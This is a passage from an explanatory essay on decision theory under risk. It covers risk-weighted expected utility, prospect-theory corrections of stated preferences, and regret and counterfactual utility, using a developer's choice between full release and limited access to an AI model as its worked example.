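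A change in the reference point can produce the Allais pattern by itself. Suppose that the developer does not distort probabilities but counts losses three times as heavily as gains. In version A they expect M, so full release offers a 10% chance of gaining 20 and a 1% chance of losing 80. Its value is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, compared with 0 for limited access, so they limit access. In version B they expect D, so every other outcome is a gain. Full release is then worth 10 and limited access 8.8, so they choose full release. If they had kept M as the reference point in version B, the values would have been −214 for full release and −213.6 for limited access, and they would have limited access again.

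The philosopher James Joyce argues that loss aversion and shifting reference points explain the Allais choices, and that both are irrational. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, accepts that some people choose for this reason but thinks that others care about the worst outcomes as such. She cites a small 2003 study by Adam Oliver, who gave 38 people Allais's choice problems with health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest rank-dependent weighting, two a shifting reference point, and three a mixture. Seven people are too few to show how common each motive is, but an adviser has reason to ask which motive a decision-maker has, because if the reference point is shifting, describing the same accident differently could change the decision.

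Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, uses the formula V above and has no reference point. She calls r the risk function. REU uses the person's own probabilities, while Quiggin's theory took the probabilities as given. The two theories differ more in purpose, since Buchak holds that a person who follows REU with a convex r can be fully rational.

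### Buchak's argument

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, starts from the idea that decision theory is about choosing means to one's ends. Her argument has four main premises:

1. A person must decide how much she values each possible outcome. Her utilities represent this.
2. She must judge how likely each option is to produce each outcome. Her probabilities represent this.
3. These two judgments leave a question open: how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better.
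4. Rationality does not dictate one answer to that question, just as it does not dictate one set of utilities. A person may answer it with a stable attitude to risk.

If the premises are true, two developers can agree on the values of G, M and D and on every probability, yet rationally disagree about version A.

A defender of expected utility will probably resist the fourth premise. She can agree that the question exists but reply that averaging is the only rational answer. Buchak says that the standard theory assumes an answer and that its defenders now need to argue for it, but she does not claim to refute this reply in advance. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes the last part of her book as a rebuttal of the existing arguments. Some of the most important concern decisions made in stages, where changing one's mind partway can leave the decision-maker worse off.

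Examples give the fourth premise some support. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a choice between 30 units of some good for certain and a coin toss for 100 units or none, where every unit adds the same utility. He expects most people to think that taking the 30 is permissible, although the toss has a higher expected utility. With r(p) = p², the toss is worth 25 units, which is less than the certain 30.

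Buchak also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about small gambles. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however wealthy she is. If she maximises expected utility, her utility curve must bend so sharply that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A risk function with r(0.5) = 0.47 and a straight utility curve explains why she refuses the small gamble, but still has her accept the larger one if the gain exceeds about $1,128.

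A stable attitude to risk still constrains preferences. Buchak replaces the strong consistency condition behind expected utility with one that applies only among options that rank the states in the same order. Suppose heads is the worse result of a coin toss for someone, and she would give up $20 if it lands tails to gain $10 if it lands heads. She need not accept the same exchange when tails is the worse result. Buchak compares this to how someone might favour taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the reverse.

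Another of her axioms ensures that the person has fixed probabilities, so giving bad outcomes extra weight doesn't mean the person thinks they are more likely. In version A, the developer can report a 1% chance of an accident to everyone else and still give the accident a weight of 1.99% in the decision. This has an advantage over building caution into the risk estimate, since an inflated estimate would mislead anyone who used it for another purpose.

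Buchak's argument makes a good case that a developer who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes is not confused. But she claims only that this attitude is permissible, so her argument gives a developer who is content to maximize expected utility no reason to become more cautious. It also doesn't settle which risk function a board should adopt when its members have different ones.

### Expected utility with richer outcomes

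In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) had earlier argued against abandoning expected utility, aiming to show that it can accommodate every preference that REU can. He describes outcomes more fully, so that "M after taking a risk" and "M after playing safe" can have different utilities.

In the release problem, one way to do this is to take the difference between an option's expected utility and its REU, and subtract it from the utility of each of the option's outcomes. This lowers every outcome of full release by 2.6 points in version A and 9.0 in version B, and every outcome of limited access in version B by 7.8. With these new utilities, a developer who maximises expected utility makes the same choices as one who follows REU with r(p) = p².

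Pettigrew prefers this approach because, if someone violates expected utility, her preferences among options do not match her estimates of their value. He gives this reason in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), one of his blog posts on the book. In version B, a developer who had to predict the utility of a full release, and was penalized in proportion to the square of the error, would do best on average by predicting 10, whereas REU assigns the release a value of 1.

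Buchak can reply that an option's value measures how good the option is as a means to the person's ends, and does not predict its result. A person who cares about guarantees may rate a gamble below its average result without expecting it to do worse than average. This reply seems adequate, but it depends on the third premise of her argument, so it will not persuade someone who already thinks that an option's value as a means is just its average result.

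If redescription allows any penalty, expected utility theory can fit any choice, which was Savage's worry about reinterpreting outcomes. The penalties of 2.6, 9.0 and 7.8 came from the REU calculation, and expected utility theory alone gives no reason to choose them. REU is more restrictive because one function r must account for all of a person's choices. To match that restriction, a defender of redescription needs an independent reason to limit the penalties, such as evidence that the developer finds M worse after running a risk.

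### Other risks in the background

A more technical objection is that REU may not support the Allais pattern once the choices are fully described, because grouping outcomes together changes the value REU assigns to a gamble. Thoma and Weisberg illustrate this with a gamble that yields 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. With r(p) = p², its value is 5/9. The lower two outcomes form a gamble worth 1/4, but replacing them with 1/4 lowers the value of the whole gamble to 4/9. Expected utility would give the same value either way.

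Buchak therefore says that people should apply REU only to outcomes that include everything they care about. A million dollars leaves too much out, since the winner may go on to live a happy life or a wretched one. Thoma and Weisberg represented this by replacing each prize in Allais's problem with a bell curve of utilities. The curves for nothing, $1 million and $5 million were centred on 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the riskier option in the first choice then had an REU of 0.900, compared with 0.887 for the "certain" million, and the Allais pattern disappeared.

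None of the exponents they tried restored it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to nearly 2.9 worked, but at 0.19 only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 did. They consider even 0.2 too small, because a person would then be almost certain that her life without the million would go less well than she would normally expect with the million.

The release problem is at least as sensitive. Suppose the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve centered on its stated value, with the variation coming from causes unrelated to the release. The next table shows full release's lead over limited access with r(p) = p².

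| Standard deviation | Lead in version A | Lead in version B | Choices in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | +0.03 | Limit, release |
| 10 | −0.37 | −0.06 | Limit, limit |
| 20 | +0.13 | −0.14 | Release, limit |
| 60 | +0.74 | +0.14 | Release, release |

At a standard deviation of 20, the developer shows the reverse of the Allais pattern, and at 60 they choose the options with the highest expected utility. The options in version B were nearly tied, so a standard deviation of about 3.6 changes that choice. In version A, the developer prefers limited access until the standard deviation reaches about 16.5.

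Buchak has two replies. The first is that bell curves are the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely but leaves a long tail of bad luck, while life without it has a long tail of good luck. With these skewed curves and a smaller gap in utility between the two prizes, she recovers the Allais pattern with r(p) = p² and a wider range of spreads. Her second reply is that people take Allais's questions at face value and treat the million as simply good. The pattern then reveals a kind of reasoning that REU captures, even if real choices are more complicated. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) claim in *No escape from Allais* to find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

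The second reply may justify still using Allais's problem as evidence, but it doesn't help a real developer. Outcome M includes futures in which the model does great good and futures in which someone steals it. A developer who follows REU has to account for that variation before trusting the answer, while one who maximises expected utility can use the average utility of M.

### Repeated decisions

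Other risks also matter when a person faces many similar gambles. Suppose the developer makes a series of independent decisions like version A, cares only about the total utility, and chooses one policy for the whole series. For a single decision, r(p) = p² lowers the value of full release by 2.6 points, which outweighs its lead of 1.2 in expected utility. Over a series, good and bad results partly cancel, so the reduction grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, while the lead grows in proportion to the number of decisions. For a series of about 20 or more decisions, full release every time is the better policy. Over 100 decisions, the reduction is about 0.57 points per decision.

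Some philosophers conclude that REU offers no real alternative to expected utility, because a life contains many gambles. If they are right, the developer should treat version A as one of many risks and release it. But this follows only if a person should choose with the whole series of gambles in mind, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires that.

The argument also holds only if the gambles are independent and no single one dominates the total. A serious accident could violate either condition. If 100 releases shared a flaw, so that all of them were unsafe or none was, and the outside events also coincided, good and bad outcomes would not cancel out. Releasing every time would be worth about 7,861 and limiting access 8,000, exactly 100 times the values for one decision. An accident that ended the series would be even worse, because no later successes could make up for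 it.

REU therefore differs most clearly from expected utility when a possible catastrophe is much larger than everything else at stake. Ordinary variation is then small compared with the gap between M and D, as in the top row of the table, and other gambles cannot offset the loss. The long-run argument is strongest for a developer's routine releases, where a bad result does little harm and the next release may make up for it.

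### Whether an attitude to risk is a desire

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, agree with Buchak that the Allais preferences can be rational, but they think REU attributes these preferences to the wrong thing. Buchak says that the risk function represents how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, which is neither a belief nor a desire. She also describes desires as attitudes that we try to make the world fit. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that attitudes to risk meet this description. By hedging her bets and turning down gambles, a cautious person tries to arrange the world so that she gets something tolerable whatever happens. They conclude that she wants her prospects to have that structure.

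In their own theory, people value chances as well as ordinary outcomes. As the chance of an accident grows, a developer's dislike of that chance could then rise steeply at first and level off, as dread did in the earlier example. The developer still maximises a single measure of value, with no separate risk function.

Buchak could answer that people can want a safe route to an end without valuing safety for itself. Someone who takes a slower but more reliable train may only want to be sure of arriving. This is plausible for many cautious people, though perhaps not for those who would feel they had wronged someone by exposing them to a risk, even if no harm followed. The two theories can recommend the same choices in the release problem, so the dispute matters mainly for what an adviser should ask. An adviser using REU asks how much weight the worst cases deserve, while one using the rival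 theory asks how bad it is in itself to run a given risk.

The theories differ when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Stefánsson and Bradley compare a coin known to be fair with one that has either two heads or two tails, where nobody knows which. Many people are equally confident of heads on each coin but would pay more to bet on the first. REU gives both bets the same value because it uses only the person's overall probability of one half. If people value chances directly, they can prefer a known 50% chance of winning to an even gamble between a 100% chance and no chance.

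A developer's 1% risk of an accident is more like the second coin. It may be an average of estimates from experts who think the model is almost certainly safe and others who put the risk at 5%. REU treats that average the same as a 1% risk measured over thousands of trials, however convex r is. Some decision theorists count this in its favour, because they think it irrational to pay more for the bet on the fair coin. A developer who wants to be more cautious when the risk estimate is poor needs a different rule, or a reason to value known chances for their own sake.

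## Correcting stated preferences before using expected utility

Many decision analysts agree with Buchak that people give bad outcomes extra weight, but don't think analysts should do so when giving advice. They think expected utility is the right guide to a risky choice, but that the utilities and probabilities people report are distorted. They therefore want to estimate the distortion and remove it from these numbers before calculating expected utility. Savage had instead corrected his own final choice.

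### The prescriptive tradition

This position comes from decision analysis, a profession that took shape in the 1960s around Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford. An analyst divides a decision into options, uncertain events and outcomes. She asks the client or outside experts for probabilities and utilities, then combines the answers using the expected-utility formula. Raiffa did not think violations of Savage's axioms counted against this practice. He argued in 1961 that if people obeyed the axioms naturally, nobody would need to be taught them.

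In 1988, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky edited a volume that treated prescriptive work as a subject alongside descriptive and normative work. *A quantitative approach to choose among multiple mutually exclusive decisions* (2018) notes that prescriptive work applies the other two. Analysts need the descriptive part because people may not answer their questions as expected utility assumes. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) points out that analysts had traditionally used expected utility both to calculate the best decision and to interpret the client's answers. It keeps expected utility for the calculation but uses prospect theory to interpret the answers.

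In principle, distorted probabilities are easier to correct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a proposal by Kőszegi and Rabin to infer a person's beliefs from her bets, compare them with observed frequencies, and work out what she would have chosen with correct beliefs. Suppose a developer in the release problem thinks that, without an outside event, the model has a one in four chance of being unsafe. With M at 80, the developer would limit access, but correcting the figure to one in eleven would favour release. However, a new kind of model has no accident record from which to get the correct figure, and no such record could exist for utilities.

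### Three ways to read one answer

In the release problem, M has a stipulated utility of 80. In practice, an analyst would have to measure it, usually by asking what chance of G, with D otherwise, would be exactly as good as M for certain. Suppose an executive answers 93%. Taken literally, that answer gives M a utility of 93. This is above the break-even value of 90.9, so access should stay limited, though limited access is better by only 0.23 of a point.

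Under prospect theory, the same answer implies a lower value. If the executive thinks of G and M as gains compared with D, she multiplies the value of G by a weight instead of by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for the weight on a gain with probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Their median estimate of γ was 0.61. For p = 0.93, the numerator is 0.957 and the denominator is 1.265, so the weight is about 0.756. The executive's answer then means M is worth only 75.6, and full release leads by 1.7 points.

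A fuller formula also allows for loss aversion. Someone offered M for certain may take it as her reference point, so that G is a gain of 100 − M and D is a loss of M. At the point of indifference, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(0.93) × (100 − M) = λ × w⁻(0.07) × M

Rearranging gives M = 100 × w⁺(0.93) / [w⁺(0.93) + λw⁻(0.07)]. Tversky and Kahneman's median for λ was 2.25, and their median parameter for losses was 0.69, which makes w⁻(0.07) about 0.137. M is therefore 100 × 0.756 / (0.756 + 0.308), or about 71.

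Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) warn in *QALYs without bias* that this formula is valid only if the certain outcome is the reference point. An executive who was counting on a successful release might compare everything with G instead. M is then a loss of 100 − M, and the gamble is a 7% chance of losing 100. Loss aversion multiplies both losses by the same factor and cancels out, so M is worth 100 × (1 − 0.137), or 86.3.

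| Interpretation of the 93% answer | Value of M | Full release's lead | Odds of safe to unsafe above which release is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 93 | −0.23 | 13.3 to 1 |
| Prospect theory, reference point D | 75.6 | +1.68 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Prospect theory, reference point M | 71.0 | +2.19 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Prospect theory, reference point G | 86.3 | +0.51 | 6.3 to 1 |

The odds in the release problem are 10 to 1, so all three corrections reverse the advice. A much milder distortion would also reverse it, since any γ below about 0.90 favours release when D is the reference point. If the parameters are right, the executive would have had to ask for roughly a 99% chance of G before the analyst advised her to limit access, whether her reference point was D or M.

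### Evidence for the correction

The best evidence that answers are distorted is that different questions give different utilities for the same outcome. Instead of asking for a probability, an analyst can describe a fixed gamble and ask which certain outcome would be equally good. Suppose a person fits Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates exactly and treats every outcome as a gain. Because w(0.5) is 0.42, she finds an outcome worth 42 to her as good as an even chance of G or D. An analyst who assumes expected utility would record that outcome's value as 50.

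The analyst then asks what chance of G would be as good as the same outcome. If the decision-maker takes the outcome as her reference point this time, she answers 70%, and the analyst records 70. The two prospect-theory formulas correct both answers to 42.

Bleichrodt and colleagues report that their correction removed the discrepancies between these two methods in an experiment. Lipman and colleagues tested a similar correction on 99 students in Rotterdam, but measured each student's probability weighting and loss aversion instead of assuming typical values. The students imagined developing a disease at 50 with 20 years left to live. In one task they accepted a risk of death for a chance of full health, and in the other they gave up years of life for full health. The two tasks gave significantly different values for all three health conditions before correction, but the differences disappeared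 afterward. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* extends the approach to conditions that people consider worse than death.

These results suggest that the corrections remove a real effect, but they do not show that the corrected value is right, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. Lipman and colleagues call for further validation and take no position on whether expected utility is the standard of rational choice. They call a departure from expected utility a bias only because it makes the two measurements disagree.

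### Parameters from other people's gambles

The parameters in the executive's case are a weaker point because they come from 25 graduate students, whom Tversky and Kahneman paid a flat $25 to consider imaginary gambles over at most $400. When the students valued the same gambles again in another session, their two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. The formula fitted well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. The executive's 7% is just inside that range, but the 1% risk that a more cautious executive would insist on is outside it. The correction is therefore least reliable for the people whose answers would still support limited access.

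A median is also weak evidence about one person. If this executive's own γ were 0.95, the version with D as the reference point would put M at 92, and she should limit access after all.

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, criticise much of the literature for estimating only some of the theory's parameters or borrowing values from earlier studies. In their experiments, undergraduates and MBA students faced real losses, and a majority behaved as if they considered only the net payment, even when an outcome was described as a loss. Correcting such a person's stated preferences for loss aversion would adjust for a distortion she does not have. Others have claimed that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, disagree and think that the measure behind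 those claims may confuse loss aversion with other effects. Even if they are right, loss aversion in an experiment is poor evidence of how strongly an executive weights a 7% chance of a disaster that mostly harms other people.

Bleichrodt and colleagues wrote that they were speculating about the biases and their sizes, and they proposed using corrected utilities only when the analyst cannot hold interactive sessions with the client. Their method suits a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, whereas an executive deciding on a release can answer more questions.

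### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They call this kind of correction "preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The correction assumes that a person has consistent preferences but makes psychological mistakes that keep her from acting on them. They compare this picture of a person to a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and argue that nobody has given a good reason to believe in such an agent.

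Infante and colleagues ask where the error is in an Allais choice. If the executive were trying to calculate expected utilities and used 0.756 instead of 0.93, she would be making a mistake. But almost nobody reasons this way, and if asked for the probability of G, she would correctly say 93%. Infante and colleagues accept that expected utility roughly describes people's choices, but this doesn't imply that people reach those choices by expected-utility reasoning. A choice that departs from the formula therefore need not involve a reasoning error.

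They also argue that better reasoning might not produce a consistent preference. In their example, Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine giving him unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control, so that he knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake. This may still not settle which is better overall. If it does not, he makes no error by following his inclination, which still depends on the display.

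Loss aversion raises the same difficulty. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman and two colleagues, people who had been given a mug asked a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The correction for the executive is right only if the extra weight on losing M is the mistake.

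Savage's revision of his own preferences shows how much depends on such assumptions. He trusted his preference for a certain prize over a ten in eleven chance of a larger one, and the executive faces a similar choice if no outside event occurs. She would refuse a ten in eleven chance of G, about 91%, because she wants 93%. Savage would presumably have accepted that refusal and limited access in both versions of the release problem. The correction instead attributes the refusal to distorted weights and recommends full release in both. Both approaches lead to choices that satisfy expected utility, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

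Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Bleichrodt and his co-authors sometimes defend their method more modestly. In this version, Bleichrodt and his co-authors concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, but they see no better assumption when someone must decide quickly with poor data. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation and do not object to it. For example, an economist whose model gives every worker one home has to assign a single address to people with two, but need not claim to have discovered where they really live. This defence works when the adjustments make little difference to the result. In the executive's case the adjustment determines the advice, so an analyst who called it a modelling convenience would be hiding the main judgment in the analysis.

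Hausman defends purification on other grounds. As Infante and colleagues explain his view, people's preferences are usually good evidence of what makes their lives go well, although satisfying those preferences is not itself what does so. Inattention or overconfidence weakens that evidence, so an economist should try to reduce their influence. This doesn't require an inner agent with a complete set of preferences, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden later acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. His defence helps more with overconfidence than with the executive's 93%, because it requires an independent reason to think her extra weight on D is a flaw.

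Another defence appeals to *structural* rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural rationality concerns how she reasons. *The econ within or the econ above* uses this distinction to explain purification without an inner rational agent. Purified preferences can then be a standard for judging the executive's attitudes and need not exist somewhere in her mind. This seems to answer the psychological complaint, but coherence alone does not determine whether she should limit access in both versions or release in both.

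*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. According to the paper, approaches differ mainly in how they infer the preferences that matter from people's behaviour. Some require those preferences not to vary with context, while others rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the judges of their own interests. If the executive's considered preferences still vary with how the question is asked, her analyst faces a similar choice.

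A rank-dependent theorist can also accept the corrected value of M but reject the advice that follows from it. The theorist agrees that 93 is the wrong utility for an executive who weights probabilities. But if the executive's weights express a reasonable attitude to risk, the analyst should use them again when comparing the options. With γ = 0.61 and D as the reference point, limited access is worth more than full release in version A (75.6 versus 73.5) but less in version B (14.8 versus 18.6).

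| Treatment of the 93% answer | Value of M | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal utility, expected utility | 93 | Limit access | Limit access |
| Corrected utility, expected utility | 75.6 | Full release | Full release |
| Corrected utility, her own weights | 75.6 | Limit access | Full release |

One answer can therefore support three policies. Using the literal 93 is not neutral either, because it builds any extra weight on the accident into the value of M, and so into every later calculation. Prospect theory may help an analyst measure utilities, but to justify dropping the weights afterwards, the analyst needs an argument that expected utility is the right norm, since experiments give only weak evidence that violating independence is a mistake.

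### Asking again

An analyst who can talk to the executive can use gentler methods, the simplest of which is to elicit the same value in several ways and see whether the answers agree. One of those ways should be the trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) explains that this method works even if people weight probabilities.

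The method uses two fixed outcomes, r and a better one R, and a fixed probability p. Starting from an outcome x₀, the analyst looks for an x₁ such that the executive is indifferent between two gambles. One gives x₁ with probability p and r otherwise, and the other gives x₀ with probability p and R otherwise. If she gives the first branch a weight of w, then

w × [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − w) × [u(R) − u(r)].

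The analyst then repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀ to find x₂. The right-hand side has not changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ is worth as much as the step from x₀ to x₁. This holds whatever w is, as long as the outcomes keep the same rank order and are all gains or all losses. If 20 such steps lead from D to G and M is at the fifteenth, M is worth 75. However, the executive has to imagine many outcomes between a serious accident and a successful release, and an error in one step carries over into the next.

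Another method is to show the executive what her answers imply and let her revise them. If M is worth 93, she should also limit access in version B, where an accident is likely anyway. If she says she would release there, she can lower the 93, change her choice in version B, or keep both answers and reject independence. Infante and colleagues note that Bleichrodt and his co-authors also recommend such interviews, but assume that the client has consistent preferences or that an interviewer can guide her to form them. An analyst who omits the third option makes the same assumption. People's commitment to an axiom seems to depend on whether they first see it as a general rule or in a particular gamble, so the analyst should also present the case for keeping the original answers. A revised answer may be a new preference rather than one the executive already had, but it is still her own, unlike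 a figure calculated from 25 students' gambles.

Some disagreement between the executive's answers will probably remain. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose discarding choices that people made when they could not attend to the information or process it properly. As Infante and colleagues describe the proposal, the analyst then ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree, and otherwise leaves them unranked. For a release decision, this means reporting the range over which the advice holds. If the odds that the model is safe are 10 to 1, full release is better for any value of M below 90.9. If experts would commit only to odds of at least 5 to 1, the break-even value falls to 83.3. At those odds, the corrected values of 71.0 and 75.6 would still support full release, but 86.3 would support limited access, so the advice would depend on which outcome the executive had taken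 as her reference point.

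## Counting regret and hope as part of the outcome

An adviser can accept the developer's choices to limit access in version A of the release problem and release fully in version B, and still recommend maximising expected utility. An accident may be worse to live with if the developer rejected a safe option than if an accident would probably have happened anyway. If so, the first accident should have a lower utility, and both choices may maximise expected utility once the outcomes include this difference.

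### The size of the penalty

In version A, full release leads by 1.2 points and has a 1% chance of causing an accident. A penalty on that accident reduces the lead by 1% of the penalty, so it must exceed 1.2/0.01 = 120 points to reverse the advice. The accident's utility would then fall from 0 to below −120, on a scale where D and G are only 100 apart. Having turned down the safe option would therefore have to matter more than the difference between an ordinary accident and a successful release.

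A penalty this large is hard to justify by regret alone. If the accident harms thousands of people, the regret of a few executives can hardly be worse than the harm itself. The penalty is easier to defend if it reflects a moral judgment, such as that the developer wronged the people it exposed to the risk. The penalty needed also depends heavily on the utility of M, because the break-even penalty is 1,000 − 11u(M). If M had a utility of 90, a penalty of just over 10 would be enough.

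Much smaller adjustments for hope and dread can change the advice, because these feelings are part of every outcome of an option, as in "M after a month of dreading an accident". Subtracting slightly more than 1.2 points from every outcome of full release would reverse the advice in version A. Hope for G would instead add points to every outcome of an option that might lead to G.

The penalty for regret must also be below 120 in version B, and it is not obvious why it would be. The release itself causes an accident only if there is no outside event and the model is unsafe, and in that state limited access would have prevented the accident in both versions.

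One possible reason is that the developer may never learn what caused the accident. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, suggest something similar for Allais's problem, where a person who wins nothing in the second choice can think that the safer gamble would probably have paid nothing too. After a full release in version B, only one accident in 90 is the developer's fault. But if regret is proportional to the probability of being at fault, a developer who doesn't know the cause feels a ninetieth of the full regret in 90% of cases. The expected regret is the same as if the developer felt full regret in the 1% of cases where it is at fault. Not knowing the cause therefore reduces expected regret only if a small probability of being at fault produces less than proportional regret.

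A better reason is that the developer minds having given up a guarantee. Limited access guarantees that there will be no accident in version A, but leaves an 89% risk of one in version B. Suppose the penalty is 150 in version A and 30 in version B. Full release is then worth 79.7 in version A, where limited access is worth 80, and 9.7 in version B, where limited access is worth 8.8, so the developer's choices maximise expected utility.

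### Broome's rule

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on such redescriptions in 1991. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain it, an analyst should distinguish two outcomes if they differ in a way that makes it rational to value them differently. An accident on a Tuesday is the same outcome as an accident on a Wednesday, unless the day matters for some further reason.

Regret passes this test easily because it is painful, and people have reason to avoid pain even when the feeling is unreasonable. But the penalty must match the actual pain, which is unlikely to be worth 120 units. A developer who appeals to responsibility instead can justify a larger penalty, but the developer is equally responsible for the accidents that the release causes in version B, so responsibility is a reason for caution in both versions. The loss of a guarantee does distinguish the versions, but Savage and Allais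 disagreed about whether it is rational to value a guarantee for its own sake, and Broome's rule, which excludes frivolous distinctions, does not settle that question.

Redescription also creates a technical problem, which Bradley and Stefánsson say Broome acknowledged. Savage's theory assumes that a person can rank acts that attach any outcome to any state. If "an accident that would have happened anyway" counts as an outcome, some of those acts are impossible. For example, no act can produce that outcome in a state where the other option would have prevented the accident.

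### Counterfactual desirability

Bradley and Stefánsson agree that what might have happened can affect the value of what did happen, but they want a theory that explains how without needing a new label for each problem. Their second example, from the economist Peter Diamond, is a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equally strong claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either patient. Expected utility seems to rule this out, because the value of the toss is the average of the two outcomes and cannot exceed both. Buchak's rule has the same difficulty, since a gamble is never worth more than its best prize under that rule.

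Bradley and Stefánsson's solution extends a decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. In the extended theory, each way also includes what would have been true under other suppositions. "Bob gets the kidney, and Ann would have got it if the coin had landed tails" can then be better than "Bob gets the kidney, and would have got it however the coin landed". In the release problem, an accident after full release when limited access would have guaranteed safety can be worse than an accident when no alternative would have guaranteed it.

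The theory distinguishes *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens matters, from *separability*, the view that the value of what would happen under one condition does not depend on what would happen under an incompatible one. A person can accept separability but reject ethical actualism. For example, they might value the fact that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and value it equally whoever gets the kidney on heads. Expected utility requires both views. Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that heads and tails cannot both occur, but Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this supports only ethical actualism, which does not by itself imply separability.

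Bradley and Stefánsson go further and conclude that rationality does not require expected utility. In their framework, the expected-utility formula also requires that what happens be probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. If you open one and find it empty, you know you would have won by opening the other. What happened and what would have happened are therefore not independent, and it is rational to think so. A follower of Savage could reply that Savage's states already specify where the prize is, and that Savage never applied the formula to suppositions about which box you open. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that expected utility does not apply in Allais's and Diamond's cases if its defenders exclude every dependence between what happens and what might have happened. The Savage reply seems to weaken the argument about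 probabilities, but it doesn't restore expected utility as a rule for people who value fairness or guarantees.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, doubt that a lost guarantee should still matter when the accident happens, since "bygones are bygones". To apply their argument to the release problem, suppose the developer first learns that there has been no outside event. Both versions then carry the same remaining risk, a 10/11 chance of G and a 1/11 chance of D. If an accident follows, the developer can compare it with the same alternatives in both versions, so there seems to be no reason to feel worse in version A.

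This is a good reason to doubt a forecast of regret, but a weaker argument against someone who values guarantees. Allais denied that a person must choose as if part of the uncertainty were already resolved, so he would not have accepted the argument's first step.

Mongin and Baccelli also object that analysts often count a feeling only where doing so produces the answer they want. If analysts count disappointment, they should count it wherever it occurs, including when a regulator imposes M on a developer who hoped for G. The disappointment rule used earlier does this, and with k = 0.8 it still produced the Allais pattern.

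### Utilities over what would have happened

According to Mongin and Baccelli, feelings fit more naturally into the evaluation of outcomes than into their definition. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) takes a similar approach in statistics. It leaves results such as G, M and D as they are, but lets the utility of a decision depend on the result of every option. Releasing and getting D can therefore have lower utility if limited access would have produced M.

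In this theory, a person ranks probability distributions over complete descriptions, each of which states the option chosen and what every option would have produced. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so it applies to these descriptions. Preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility defined over the descriptions. The same preferences can violate the axioms if outcomes include only the results people actually get.

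Koch and colleagues illustrate this with Kahneman and Tversky's choices between gambles on 3,000 and 4,000. If outcomes are described only by the money won, the second pair mixes each option in the first with the same chance of nothing, so people's usual preferences violate independence. If outcomes also include what the person chose, the added outcome is "chose the 4,000 gamble and won nothing" in one mixture and "chose the 3,000 gamble and won nothing" in the other. Independence does not apply because these outcomes differ.

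Any two options differ in this way, so independence alone can never require someone's choice in one problem to match their choice in another. The theory constrains choices more if the person uses the same counterfactual utility in every problem. In the release problem, either full release leads to G or D while limited access leads to M, or both options lead to the same result. If the developer is indifferent whenever both options lead to the same result, the outside event doesn't affect the comparison, and the theory ranks the options the same way in versions A and B. Koch and colleagues assume that the gambles in Kahneman and Tversky's problem are statistically independent, and regret theory needed the same assumption. To count the loss of a guarantee, the developer must include the guarantee in the description of the outcome, as Bradley and Stefánsson do.

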